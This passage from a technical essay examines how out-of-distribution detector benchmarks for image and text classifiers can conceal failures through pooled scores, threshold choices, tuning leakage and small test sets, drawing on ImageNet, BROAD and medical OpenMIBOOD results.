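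DART's most revealing failure came when the ID images were more severely corrupted than the outliers. With ID images at severity 5 and outliers at severity 1, its AUROC was 0.29%. It separated the two groups almost perfectly but swapped their labels, probably because the badly corrupted ID images had lower MSP than the mildly corrupted outliers. Full-spectrum tests have a similar imbalance because they compare corrupted images of known classes with clean images of new classes, so DART's results under shared corruption are no evidence that it would do well on them.

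DART may also be detecting differences other than new classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 59.5% of the Places images they inspected, yet DART scores 96.3% on the clean version of this set. A detector of new classes should have trouble with an outlier set that mostly shows known ones. DART compares the averages of two collections, so it can use any difference between scene photographs and ImageNet photographs, including framing. This may help detect when a camera has moved to a new kind of place, but it isn't the same as recognising a new class.

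### Does tolerance hide harmful corruption?

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for accepting shifted images. First, a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurry dog something new. Second, a system that refuses flagged images makes no use of the classifier's ability to classify blurry ones correctly. The second reason applies only when the classifier has that ability.

Classifiers often mislabel shifted images of classes they know. The accuracy Zhang and colleagues report for their ResNet-50 drops from 76.2% in the standard test to 54.35% in the full-spectrum test, apparently because the second figure includes the shifted images. If so, the network classifies only about 35% of the 50,000 added images correctly, and a detector that accepted all of them would accept more than 32,000 misclassified images.

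A single detector could still rank images perfectly for both goals. If it ranked correctly classified images as the most familiar, misclassified images of known classes next, and new classes as the most unusual, it would get an AUROC of 100% both at full-spectrum detection and at catching errors. The goals conflict once a threshold is set, because the detector must then either accept or reject the misclassified images of known classes.

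Today's detectors are nowhere near that ideal ranking. A more modest goal is a detector that recognises every image the classifier gets wrong but can't tell a misclassified known object from a new one. It would win every comparison with a correctly classified image and half of those with a misclassified one, for a full-spectrum AUROC of

54.35 + 45.65 / 2 ≈ 77.2%.

MSP's 60.8% on the near sets is far below this, so a large part of its shortfall can't be excused as caution about errors.

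Yang and colleagues' results on shifted images support the same conclusion. The team also scored the detectors on failure detection, using the same images. The first two columns below repeat the earlier figures for accepting all shifted images.

| Detector | ImageNet-C, accept all | ImageNet-R, accept all | ImageNet-C, flag errors | ImageNet-R, flag errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.5% | 48.0% | 80.8% | 76.1% |
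| Energy | 51.5% | 38.9% | 75.5% | 66.4% |
| ViM | 46.4% | 35.9% | 70.7% | 67.1% |
| KNN | 39.7% | 36.9% | 51.9% | 52.7% |

MSP does best in every column, so among these detectors, more tolerance doesn't come with worse error detection. The results of the two tests agree partly because both tests include the comparisons between correctly classified shifted images and new classes. Still, if there were a strong trade-off between the two goals, at least some detectors should have done well at one and badly at the other.

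The table also shows that some of the apparent intolerance is useful, because it flags images that the network misclassified. MSP scores only 48.0% on ImageNet-R, but many of the renditions it ranks as unusual are ones the network got wrong. Among correctly classified images, the threshold test above found that MSP rejects fewer renditions than corrupted photographs, even though its AUROC is lower on the renditions. Classifier errors probably account for much of that gap in AUROC.

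Improving the classifier avoids the conflict for every image it learns to classify correctly. AugMix raised full-spectrum accuracy from 54.35% to 57.46%. The additional 3.1% of images classified correctly can add at most 3.1 points of AUROC, even if SHE ranked them wrongly in every comparison before and correctly in every comparison after. SHE gained 8.4 points on the near sets, so most of its gain came from images whose correctness didn't change. Some of those may be images the classifier still gets wrong, which SHE now ranks as more familiar than before. Zhang and colleagues don't report separate scores for correctly classified and misclassified images, which an operator would need before trusting the more tolerant detector.

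## How pooled scores conceal failures

With BROAD's vision transformer, the all-layer Mahalanobis detector has a higher average AUROC than MSP, 73.8% to 72.9%. That average hides a serious failure on photographs that show several known classes. MSP scores 71.9% on these photographs, but the Mahalanobis detector scores only 26.1%, which means it usually ranks them as more familiar than ordinary ImageNet photographs.

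### Three ways to pool

A tester with several outlier sets can merge all the images and compute one AUROC, average the AUROCs of the datasets, or average within each family first and then across families. With a fixed ID set, the mixture rule makes all three a weighted mean of the same per-dataset AUROCs, so they differ only in the weights. These are the weights for the five ImageNet-1K outlier sets that Zhang and colleagues use:

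| | Merging images | Averaging datasets | Averaging families |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 56.7% | 20% | 25% |
| NINCO (near) | 6.8% | 20% | 25% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 11.6% | 20% | 16.7% |
| Textures (far) | 6.5% | 20% | 16.7% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 18.4% | 20% | 16.7% |
| *All near sets* | *63.5%* | *40%* | *50%* |

Merging only the near sets would give SSB-hard 89% of the weight in the near score, although about two in five of its images show an object from a known class.

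Zhang and colleagues average the datasets within each group and report near and far separately, which avoids the last step of pooling. A reader who averages the two columns to find an overall winner performs that step anyway. The weights in the table reflect how many images somebody collected or how many datasets were available, not what any real system will encounter.

### A winner that depends on the mix

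On ImageNet-1K, ViM beats MSP on the far sets and loses to it on the near ones. If w is the weight of the near sets, the pooled scores are

MSP: 76.02w + 85.23(1 − w)

ViM: 72.08w + 92.68(1 − w).

| Weight of near sets | MSP | ViM |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 81.5% | 84.4% |
| 50% | 80.6% | 82.4% |
| 65.4% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| 80% | 77.9% | 76.2% |

ViM wins when the groups have equal weight, and MSP wins once near outliers make up more than about 65% of the mix. Merging the images would give near outliers 63.5% of the weight, just below that threshold. Merging would also change how much each dataset counts within its group, so the winner would depend on the scores for each dataset.

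The 65% break-even is approximate because both sets of scores come from a single ResNet-50. If ViM's near score were one point higher, the break-even would move to 72%, but ViM would still win with equal weights and lose with mostly near outliers.

### An average above a failure

Guille-Escuret and colleagues average over BROAD's five kinds of shift, which are families in the same sense as near and far. The all-layer Mahalanobis detector beats MSP on three of them, by wide margins:

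| Family (ViT) | MSP | Mahalanobis, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| New classes | 90.6% | 89.2% |
| Adversarial attacks | 58.5% | 85.6% |
| Synthetic images | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| Corruptions | 78.6% | 95.6% |
| Several known classes | 71.9% | 26.1% |
| *Average* | *72.9%* | *73.8%* |

The failure has a weight of 20% in this average. If the weight rose to just 21.6%, MSP would overtake the Mahalanobis detector and reverse the published order. Averaging over BROAD's twelve datasets instead would cut the weight to one twelfth, since only one dataset has several classes per image. The Mahalanobis detector would then lead by 82.7% to 75.4%. Adding more corruption datasets would increase its lead without fixing the failure.

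The source of the photographs is unlikely to explain the 26.1%, since the same detector scores 46.7% on COCO photographs that show only one of the classes.

Averages within a family can also conceal failures. With BROAD's ResNet-50, ViM averages 53.3% on synthetic images, close to the 50% expected from guessing, because it scores 74.1% on images from Stable Diffusion and 32.5% on images from BigGAN. Its score helps distinguish both sets from in-distribution images, but it tends to rate the BigGAN images as more familiar than the in-distribution ones. Energy averages 59.6% on adversarial attacks, but its scores on the four versions range from 18.5% to 84.5%. The lowest is for an attack designed against the network under test, which a security team would worry about most.

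Images in the same family don't always belong together. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) examines the four outlier sets that ImageNet papers traditionally used, all labelled far-OOD. One image in these sets is a re-encoded copy of an ImageNet validation image.

### How FPR@95 can miss a small family

When outliers are the positive class, FPR@95 is measured at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of them. If the tester sets that threshold on a merged pool of outliers, the detector may miss any 5% of the pool, including a whole family of outliers if that family makes up no more than 5%.

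Suppose the detector separates most outliers perfectly but gives one hard family the same scores as ID images. The pooled results depend on how much of the pool the hard family makes up:

| Hard family's share | FPR@95, outliers positive | FPR@95, ID positive | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 4.8% | 97.5% |
| 6% | 17% | 5.7% | 97% |
| 10% | 50% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 20% | 75% | 19% | 90% |

In the first row, the detector misses every image in the hard family and still gets an FPR@95 of 0%, the same score it would get if it caught them all. Once hard images make up more than 5% of the pool, the threshold has to drop far enough to catch some of them, and false alarms rise steeply even though the detector is the same in every row.

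NINCO makes up 6.8% of the merged ImageNet outliers. A detector could therefore miss 73% of the NINCO images, catch everything else, and still catch 95% of the merged outliers.

*Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), which applies detectors to arc welding, treats ID as the positive class and calls the threshold arbitrary. Under this definition, the hard family raises the pooled figure in proportion to its share. A rise from 0% to 4.8% therefore looks like a slight weakness across all families, even though the detector fails completely on one of them.

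Papers also use different names for the same error rate, which can add to the confusion. Tajwar and colleagues treat in-distribution (ID) images as the positive class but set the threshold to catch 95% of outliers. They call the share of ID images flagged at that threshold FNR@95, and note that other work calls it FPR@95.

When outliers are the positive class, pooled FPR@95 lets a detector miss 5% of all outliers, even if every miss comes from the same family. Computing FPR@95 separately for each family and then averaging avoids this problem, but it gives each family its own threshold. An operator with one threshold can't reproduce the average.

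### AUPR depends on how many outliers there are

Some papers also report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. With outliers as the positive class, recall is the share of outliers caught and precision is the share of flagged images that really are outliers. If outliers make up a share π of the test, then

precision = π · TPR / [π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR],

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates.

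A detector that catches 80% of outliers and wrongly flags 10% of in-distribution (ID) images has a precision of 88.9% when half the images are outliers. Its precision falls to 47.1% when 10% are outliers and to 7.5% when 1% are. AUROC does not depend on the share of outliers, but AUPR does, and random guessing gives an AUPR about equal to that share.

Zhang and colleagues test ImageNet detectors with 45,000 in-distribution images. With that many, random guessing would get an AUPR of about 52% on SSB-hard and 12% on NINCO, only because SSB-hard has more images. Averaging the two AUPRs would therefore mix detection quality with dataset size. Merging all five outlier sets would raise the AUPR of random guessing to about 66%, so the pooled AUPR could go up even if the detector got worse.

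The dependence on π is useful if the test has the same share of outliers as the deployed system, because an operator cares how many alerts are false. Few benchmarks match that share. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, kept a one-to-one ratio of ID images to outliers. This makes AUPRs comparable across datasets, but it also makes precision far higher than it would be where outliers are rare.

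### Equal AUROCs, different thresholds

Two families can have the same AUROC and still need different thresholds. Suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each family below has an AUROC of 92.1%:

| Outlier scores | Caught when 95% of ID images pass | ID images flagged when 95% of outliers are caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 1.58, standard deviation 0.5 | 45% | 22% |
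| Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 64% | 36% |
| Mean 4.47, standard deviation 3 | 83% | 68% |

The family with widely spread scores is the easiest to detect at the usual threshold, because many of its images have extreme scores. But others score below the ID average, so detecting nearly all of the family requires wrongly flagging more ID images than for any other family. The two versions of FPR@95 therefore rank the families in opposite orders, even though their AUROCs are equal.

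Guille-Escuret and colleagues leave out FPR@95 and AUPR because they consider both redundant with AUROC. That may be roughly true for their datasets, but it isn't true in general, so a tester can't assume it for a new family.

Using CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, Jaziri and colleagues found that flipped CIFAR-10 images and images altered by an adversarial attack scored closer to the in-distribution images than butterflies and handwritten digits did. The order was similar across detectors. A strict threshold could therefore miss many more of the flipped images than of the digits.

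Averaging AUROC across families can also conceal a failure when each family has its own ID images. Suppose a camera's daytime ID images score 1 and 2 and its daytime outliers 3 and 4, while at night the ID images score 5 and 6 and the outliers 7 and 8. The AUROC is 100% for both day and night, so the average is also 100%. But no single threshold works for both, because any threshold that catches the daytime outliers also flags every ID image at night. Merging the day and night images before computing the AUROC lowers it to 75%.

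In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) argue that the standard measures take too little account of the threshold. They propose AUTC, the area under the threshold curve, which penalises poor separation between in-distribution and outlier scores. A wide gap makes a threshold easier to place, but taking the logarithm of every score can change a measure that depends on gaps, even though the detector can still make exactly the same decisions. AUTC also doesn't show which family the detector handles badly unless the tester computes it for each one.

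### When a weighted mean is the right answer

Pooling can be justified because an operator has to pick one detector, and a fault on inputs that almost never occur shouldn't decide the choice. If the weights match the mix of outliers in deployment, the pooled AUROC is the probability that a random outlier from deployment scores as more unusual than a random in-distribution image.

Costs can go into the weights too. At a threshold λ, the expected cost per image is

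π_ID · a · FPR(λ) + Σ_f π_f · c_f · M_f(λ),

where π_ID is the share of ID images, a is the cost of a false alarm, π_f is the share of family f, c_f is the cost of missing one of its images and M_f is the fraction missed. If two detectors flag the same share of ID images, only the second term matters, and each family's weight is π_f · c_f.

Suppose near and far outliers are equally common, but missing a near one is three times as harmful. Near outliers then get 75% of the weight. Using AUROCs in place of catch rates, MSP scores 78.3% and ViM 77.2%, although ViM scored higher with equal weights. A real decision should use the miss rates at the chosen threshold, for the reasons in the previous table.

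This defence is correct, but it supports only averages whose weights somebody has justified. Hodge and colleagues point out that treating missed outliers and false alarms equally can mislead. They consider avoiding missed outliers more important than a high AUROC, though too many false alarms would slow the system and make operators distrust it. An unweighted benchmark average does not account for the different consequences of these errors.

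The mix of outliers is also hard to know, since outliers are inputs the developers didn't train for. Logs from a similar system can help developers estimate how often blurred images and common new objects will appear. They help much less with attacks, because an attacker who learns that a detector misses one family of outliers can send only that family.

An operator who doesn't know the exact mix but is confident that near outliers will have less than half the weight can still choose ViM over MSP, because the break-even weight is about 65%. If the plausible range includes 65%, the averages don't show which detector is better.

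Even a correctly weighted mean can hide the fact that two detectors have complementary strengths. If photographs with several known classes were 5% of the outliers and BROAD's other four families shared the rest equally, the all-layer Mahalanobis detector would average 82.7% and MSP 73.0%, so the Mahalanobis detector would be the better choice of the two. But the separate scores show that MSP does well on photographs with several known classes, where the Mahalanobis detector fails, so it may be better to use both.

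Guille-Escuret and colleagues similarly combined MSP, maximum logit, energy and two versions of the Mahalanobis detector in a fast ensemble. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the five scores on correctly classified ID images, so that an unusual combination of scores suggests an outlier. On the ViT, the ensemble scores 72.6% on photographs with several classes and averages 82.7%, while adding about 25% to the computing time. A tester who saw only the two detectors' scores of 73.8% and 72.9% would have little reason to expect that combining them could help so much.

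### Worst family, average rank or the full table

Reporting the score on the worst family is the most direct way to stop an average from hiding a failure. Among the 17 single detectors in BROAD, the last-layer Mahalanobis detector has the best average on the ViT, 77.6%, but GradNorm has the best worst-family score, 65.2%. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* finds a similar difference across 17 domains, using a measure where lower is better. The Mahalanobis detector has the best mean, but its worst result is 96, on ImageNet. NegLabel, which compares an image with labels for things outside the known classes, has the best worst result of any detector but still fails badly on CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

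A worst-family score depends heavily on which families the tester includes. With all five BROAD families, the all-layer Mahalanobis detector has the second-lowest worst-family score of the 17 detectors. If the tester leaves out one dataset, the photographs that show several classes, the same detector has the highest, at 72.5%. The score also doesn't reflect performance on families nobody thought to include, which is a serious limit for a measure meant to guard against surprises.

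Testers can check whether the conclusion changes when they leave out each family in turn. *One Model, Many Behaviors* repeated its analysis of variance four times, leaving out a different outlier group each time. Doing the same for a ranking would take almost no extra work, because the tester already has all the scores.

The minimum score is also sensitive to measurement noise. Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 80% on every family, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest of five measurements would average 77.7%, and the lowest of ten would average 76.9%. Testing more families would therefore make the detector look worse, even though its true performance is unchanged.

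*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) describes the same problem in measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups. Random error makes these measures, including the maximum difference, too large on average. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) adds that they can't be compared fairly across different ways of dividing the data, because the size of the bias can change. It gives a simple correction for the variance between groups, which is to subtract the average squared standard error. There is no equally simple correction for a minimum.

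The noise to expect in a detector's score depends on whether the tester wants to draw conclusions about one trained model or about the detector across training runs. When Szyc and colleagues drew 10,000 outliers at random 100 times from a larger set, the AUROC varied by only about 1 point. They then trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times with different random seeds. The ResNet's accuracy varied by about 0.3 points, but KNN's AUROC on house numbers varied by 50 points, and KNN ranked first of seven detectors in some runs and last in others.

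That result is extreme, and much of the instability probably comes from the particular setup, since KNN's far score on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of only 0.14 points over Zhang and colleagues' three training runs. Still, anyone claiming that one method is better than another should train several networks and report intervals, as Szyc and colleagues recommend. An operator testing one finished network doesn't need to know how a retrained copy would behave, so they can focus mainly on the choice of images.

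Average rank prevents any one family from dominating, but it discards the size of every difference. On the ViT, the all-layer Mahalanobis detector ranks last of 17 on photographs with several classes, and it would keep that rank with any score from 0% to 36%. Its average rank over the five families is still 6.8, much better than MSP's 11.0. DICE has the third-best average rank, 6.4, despite scoring 55.7% on new classes.

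A detector's rank also depends on which others it is compared with. ASH and energy have identical scores in all five families on the ViT, so any detector that loses to one also loses to the other and drops two places. Adding more variants of energy would push that detector down further.

The full table avoids these problems, but readers must then choose a detector themselves. Guille-Escuret and colleagues say that almost all their detectors are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other detector is at least as good on every test and better on at least one. If so, the choice would nearly always depend on how much weight each test gets.

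In their family averages for the ViT, six of the 17 detectors each do worse than one particular rival in all five families. MSP, for example, always loses to DOCTOR, which was designed to catch misclassifications, although four of the five margins are under one point. Noise aside, a tester can drop those six without knowing the deployment mix, and needs to weight the families only to choose among the other 11.

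## Choosing, tuning and reporting a test suite by family

A published benchmark can narrow the choice of detectors, but it can't show whether one is good enough for a particular camera or hospital. To find that out, a tester needs images like those the system will receive, and has to make most of the important choices before running any detector.

### A procedure in six steps

1. List the shifts you expect in use. Logs from similar systems and the people who maintain them are better guides than existing benchmarks. A wildlife camera, for example, will record fog, running animals, passing cars and species outside its training list.
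2. Decide whether the detector should accept or flag each shift, using one of the four labelling rules. Write this down before looking at any scores, because it is tempting to relabel a family that a favourite detector handles badly.
3. Choose at least two test sets per family, from different sources. With only one set, nobody can tell a weakness on the family from a quirk of the set.
4. Reserve validation data for choosing the detectors' settings. The validation outliers should share neither classes nor sources with the test outliers.
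5. Set one threshold per detector, using ID images outside the test. Base it on how many false alarms the operator can afford to check.
6. Report the AUROC and the share of images flagged for every set, with an interval around each figure.

The fifth step needs many ID images. If the threshold lets 95% of n images pass, the share of future ID images it flags has a standard error of about √(0.05 × 0.95 / n). With 250 images, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so the real false-alarm rate could easily be 3% or 7%. With 5,000 images, it is 0.3 points.

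### A filled-in table

The figures in this table are invented. They describe two detectors for a wildlife-camera classifier that covers 40 species. Each threshold lets 95% of clear photographs of those species pass, and a person checks everything the detector flags. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Test set | Family | Wanted | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known species, clear | ID | Accept | 5% (4–6) | 5% (4–6) |
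| Known species, fog | Corruption | Accept | 9% (7–11) | 31% (27–35) |
| Known species, motion blur | Corruption | Accept | 12% (9–15) | 38% (34–42) |
| New mammals | Near | Flag | 46% (36–56) | 41% (31–52) |
| New birds | Near | Flag | 38% (28–49) | 33% (23–44) |
| Vehicles | Far | Flag | 71% (66–76) | 97% (95–98) |
| Covered lens | Far | Flag | 62% (57–67) | 99% (98–100) |

The table shows that detector A sends about one in twenty clear photographs to a person, and about one in ten foggy or blurred ones. It catches fewer than half of the new species and about two thirds of the vehicles and covered lenses. Detector B catches nearly all the vehicles and covered lenses, but it also sends about a third of the foggy and blurred photographs to a person.

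To decide, the operator also needs to know how common each kind of photograph is. Suppose the cameras take 10,000 photographs a week: 8,500 clear ones of known species, 1,000 foggy or blurred ones, 300 of new species, and 200 of vehicles or covered lenses. If the two sets in each family are equally common, A flags about 789 photographs a week and B about 1,077. If staff can check only 900 a week, only A is workable at this threshold.

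But A misses about 174 of the 300 photographs of new species. The operator could reasonably use it for sorting common animals, but shouldn't take a week without alarms as evidence that no new species has appeared. A simple brightness check would catch most covered lenses, so that row is no reason to reject A.

The choice depends on how many photographs are foggy or blurred. With only 100 of these a week and 9,400 clear ones, B would flag about 812 photographs, which the staff could handle. B would then probably be the better choice, since it catches far more of the unrelated images and the table doesn't show that it is worse on new species.

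### Tuning on the wrong outliers

Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as k in KNN, the clipping limit in ReAct or the share of activations that ASH removes. Tuning leakage occurs when the outliers used to choose these settings resemble the test outliers more closely than they resemble the outliers the detector will meet in use. The detector then scores better on the test than it would in use.

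The crudest way to tune a detector is to choose its settings on the test images. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by tuning on outliers from other classes and keeping the settings with the highest AUROC on those outliers.

However, tuning can still leak information about a test set's source and family. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues set aside some OpenImage-O images as validation outliers and use the rest as one of the far test sets. For CIFAR, their validation outliers are 1,000 images from 20 held-out classes of TinyImageNet, which is one of the near test sets. The ImageNet detectors are therefore tuned to a far set and the CIFAR detectors to a near one.

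This plausibly favours far performance on ImageNet, but it can't explain all of the difference between near and far performance. Maximum logit has no settings to choose, yet it beats MSP by 4.3 points on the far sets and only 0.4 on the near ones. On CIFAR-10, ASH does badly on the near sets even though its validation outliers came from a near set.

A tester can measure the effect by tuning each detector twice, once on near validation outliers and once on far ones, and testing both versions on both groups. These AUROCs are invented:

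| Settings chosen on | Near test | Far test |
|---|---|---|
| Near validation outliers | 78% | 92% |
| Far validation outliers | 75% | 95% |

Here, the settings chosen on far validation data lower the score on the near sets by 3 points. If a detector with no settings to tune scored 77% on the near sets, the choice of validation data would determine which detector scored higher. Every detector compared should get the same number of candidate settings, because a method with more options is more likely to find one that scores well by chance.

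To estimate how a detector will perform on a shift nobody anticipated, testers can also leave a whole family out of tuning and then test on that family. The scores are lower but more realistic.

The best validation score shouldn't appear in the final table, because picking the highest score tends to overstate performance. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and each validation score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 1.9 points too high on average.

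### Intervals by resampling

The bootstrap estimates how much a score would vary if the tester collected the test images again. It does this by repeatedly drawing new test sets, with replacement, from the images already collected. For a test of new classes, the steps are:

1. Draw as many outlier classes as the set contains, with replacement. Some classes will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each drawn class, draw as many images as it has, again with replacement.
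3. Draw the ID images with replacement. If several come from the same patient or camera, draw patients or cameras first.
4. Compute the AUROC and the share flagged for every detector.
5. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each figure.

To include the uncertainty of the threshold, the tester should also resample the images that set it and recompute it each time.

The outlier classes need resampling because they represent all the new classes a system could encounter. The known classes don't need it because the classifier has a fixed list of them. Resampling just the images would estimate only how well the detector would do on more images of the same outlier classes.

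Similarity between images of the same class can make the confidence interval much wider. NINCO has 5,879 images from 64 classes, or about 92 per class. If a tenth of the variation in how easily the detector flags an image comes from the image's class, the variance of the average is about 1 + 91 × 0.1 ≈ 10 times what it would be with independent images. NINCO then provides about as much information as 580 independent images, and the part of the interval that comes from the outliers is about three times as wide.

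When comparing two detectors, the tester should compute the difference between them in every resample and report an interval for that difference. Both detectors score the same images, so much of the chance variation cancels out. Heavily overlapping intervals, like those for new birds in the invented table above, don't by themselves show that A and B are equally good. If the interval for the difference ran from −1 to 11 points, the result would favour A without establishing that it is better.

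Resampling images doesn't measure how much the result depends on training, because every resample uses the same network. On the CIFAR-10 near sets, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 84.2% over Zhang and colleagues' three training runs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With three runs, the usual 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 4.3 standard errors, or about 78% to 90% here. MSP averaged 88.0% with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, so its interval extends 0.6 points on each side. The Mahalanobis detector's average is 3.8 points lower, but three runs are too few to establish that it is the worse method.

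Operators who retrain their classifier every few months also need repeated runs. The ImageNet-1K results come from a single network, so they can't be used to calculate an interval across runs.

### Three medical test suites

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) follow a similar plan for medical images. They ran 24 post-hoc detectors on three benchmarks with 14 datasets in total:

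| | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's task | Recognise dividing cells in tumour slides | Name the instrument in gallbladder surgery | Tell Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing in brain MRI |
| Changed appearance | Other slide scanners | Medium or heavy smoke | Another MRI scanner or type of MRI scan |
| Near-OOD | Other tumour types, some from dogs | Other instruments and operations | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans |
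| Far-OOD | Cells with other stains | Bowel polyps, eye surgery | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

Gutbrod and colleagues want the detector to flag images with changed appearance, the opposite of the full-spectrum rule. They argue that medical training data is often too scarce to make a classifier robust to a new scanner, so detecting scans from the new scanner may help more. This rule makes sense for a hospital that would send such scans to a specialist anyway, but it treats them as outliers even when the classifier labels them correctly.

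The CT scans show why the label needs a separate decision. They come from people in the same study as the MRI scans and have the same diagnoses, so strictly speaking only their appearance has changed. Gutbrod and colleagues still count them as near-OOD because they expect the classifier to be unreliable on them. A tester could check this by measuring the classifier's accuracy on the CT scans.

The table gives AUROCs in percent for changed appearance, near-OOD and far-OOD, in that order:

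| Detector | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 99.2 / 91.8 / 100.0 | 65.1 / 97.1 / 98.5 | 100.0 / 99.5 / 100.0 |
| ViM | 59.7 / 62.7 / 84.8 | 72.4 / 81.1 / 55.3 | 98.8 / 98.4 / 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 58.6 / 63.2 / 90.9 | 56.0 / 76.5 / 51.5 | 96.3 / 96.2 / 100.0 |
| KNN | 58.0 / 61.6 / 90.2 | 34.1 / 55.4 / 37.8 | 98.8 / 97.7 / 100.0 |
| ASH | 53.9 / 56.0 / 82.7 | 46.0 / 40.2 / 65.1 | 70.7 / 76.5 / 91.5 |
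| MSP | 53.4 / 55.9 / 80.9 | 32.0 / 50.2 / 32.5 | 37.0 / 53.5 / 78.5 |
| Energy | 54.5 / 56.9 / 84.5 | 32.0 / 40.2 / 34.3 | 33.9 / 49.4 / 69.7 |

The ImageNet ranking did not hold on the medical near sets. ASH, the best post-hoc detector in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-1K tests, averaged only 57.6%, while the all-layer Mahalanobis detector, among the worst on ImageNet, averaged 96.1%. Detectors that use features generally did better than those that use only logits.

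Far outliers are usually easier to detect than near ones, but on PhaKIR they can be harder. ViM scores 81.1% on the near sets and 55.3% on the far ones, and MSP usually ranks bowel polyps and eye surgery as more familiar than ordinary gallbladder surgery.

Logit-based detectors struggle partly because the classifier is overconfident on new instruments. The PhaKIR classifier's confidence averages 79% when it labels a familiar instrument "grasper", but its confidence in that label averages 94% on frames of robotic surgery in pigs. The robotic instruments also lie close to the graspers in feature space. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images suit feature-based detectors because their pixel values vary less and the classifiers have fewer classes. This is plausible, but they didn't vary either factor on its own, and the networks and tuning also differ from those used on ImageNet.

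### What the winning score is made of

The all-layer Mahalanobis detector averages 91.8% across the seven groups of slides in the MIDOG near sets. In five groups, both the tumour type and the scanning or staining differ from the training slides, and the detector averages 99.5%. It scores only 71.5% and 73.8% on the other two, which come from the same institute and scanner as the training slides and use the same stain. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that the detector relies heavily on covariate shift and warn that its results may mislead. A hospital with one scanner should therefore expect a score closer to 72% than 92% on a new tumour type.

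Even 72% may be too high because of tuning leakage. The detector takes a weighted average of distances from several layers, and a logistic regression learns the weights from ID images and validation outliers. These outliers come from other slides of the same seven near groups, so the detector was tuned on examples of the tumour types, scanners and stains in the near test. Leakage can't explain all of the detector's results, though, because on MIDOG it scores 99.2% on images with changed appearance and 100% on far outliers, and neither set was used to learn the weights.

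Learned weights also make a detector harder to reproduce. On the ImageNet-1K benchmark, Zhang and colleagues report 49.7% on near-OOD data and 67.5% on far-OOD data for the all-layer Mahalanobis detector, while Gutbrod and colleagues report 54.5% and 74.5%. The two papers' results for ViM and the one-layer version match to two decimals, so the gap is unlikely to come from using different networks.

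On frames with medium smoke, MSP scores 23.8% and KNN 24.0%, so both usually rank a smoky frame as more familiar than a clear one. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the smoke is often faint and away from the instrument, which the classifier mostly relies on. That would explain scores near 50%, but not scores this far below it.

The way they split the videos may explain the rest. All 427 clear test frames come from one operation that the network never trained on. The smoky test frames come from five operations, four of which supplied the training images. A smoky frame from one of those four could easily resemble the training data more than a clear frame from the unseen operation does. Comparing clear and smoky frames from the same unseen operation would remove this difference.

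The paper's explanation of ViM's performance on these frames also conflicts with its results. The text describes a related detector, Residual, as robust to medium smoke and ViM as much worse, but the detailed results give ViM 63.6% and Residual 39.1%.

### Few familiar images

Medical benchmarks often have thousands of outliers but few ID images. MIDOG has 251 ID test images, PhaKIR 427 and OASIS-3 181. With a very large outlier set, the AUROC is the average, over ID images, of the share of outliers that score as more unusual. For a detector at chance, this share is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12 and a standard error of

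SE ≈ 1 / √(12 n),

where n is the number of independent ID images. For 251 images this is 1.8 points, so the 95% interval is about 3.6 points on each side. ViM, KNN and the one-layer Mahalanobis detector lie within 1.6 points of each other on the MIDOG near sets, and their order means little without an interval for the differences.

The real uncertainty is larger, because the 251 images come from only five slides. Bootstrapping over so few slides would give a rough estimate, and bootstrapping over operations would be impossible for PhaKIR, whose frames all come from one operation. A few frames from several more operations would help much more than extra frames from the same video. Gutbrod and colleagues also trained each classifier only once.

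The false positives in the published FPR@95 must be ID images, and the threshold must be the one that catches 95% of outliers. This can also be worked out because the ID sets are small: the MIDOG values, such as 0.80%, 1.20% and 3.59%, are all multiples of 1/251. The paper's own definition, the false-positive rate when 95% of the ID data is correctly classified, suggests instead that the false positives are outliers.

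### Shifts in text

A text classifier needs separate families for the same reason. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) distinguish semantic shift from background shift, a change in features such as style or subject that don't determine the label. Restaurant reviews would be a background shift for a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews, because they still express praise or complaint.

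They compared two kinds of detector on 14 pairs of English datasets. Confidence-based detectors, such as MSP, use the classifier's output. Density-based detectors use a language model to estimate how probable the text is, usually through its perplexity, exp[−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁)], where w₁ to wₙ are the words or word pieces. High perplexity means the wording is unusual.

The density-based detectors were better at detecting background shift and worse at detecting semantic shift. This makes sense because a restaurant review uses different words from a film review, while a request of an unknown type may use ordinary ones. A team that wants to accept reviews of new products therefore has a reason to avoid the density-based detector, even if it has the higher average.

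### Combining detectors

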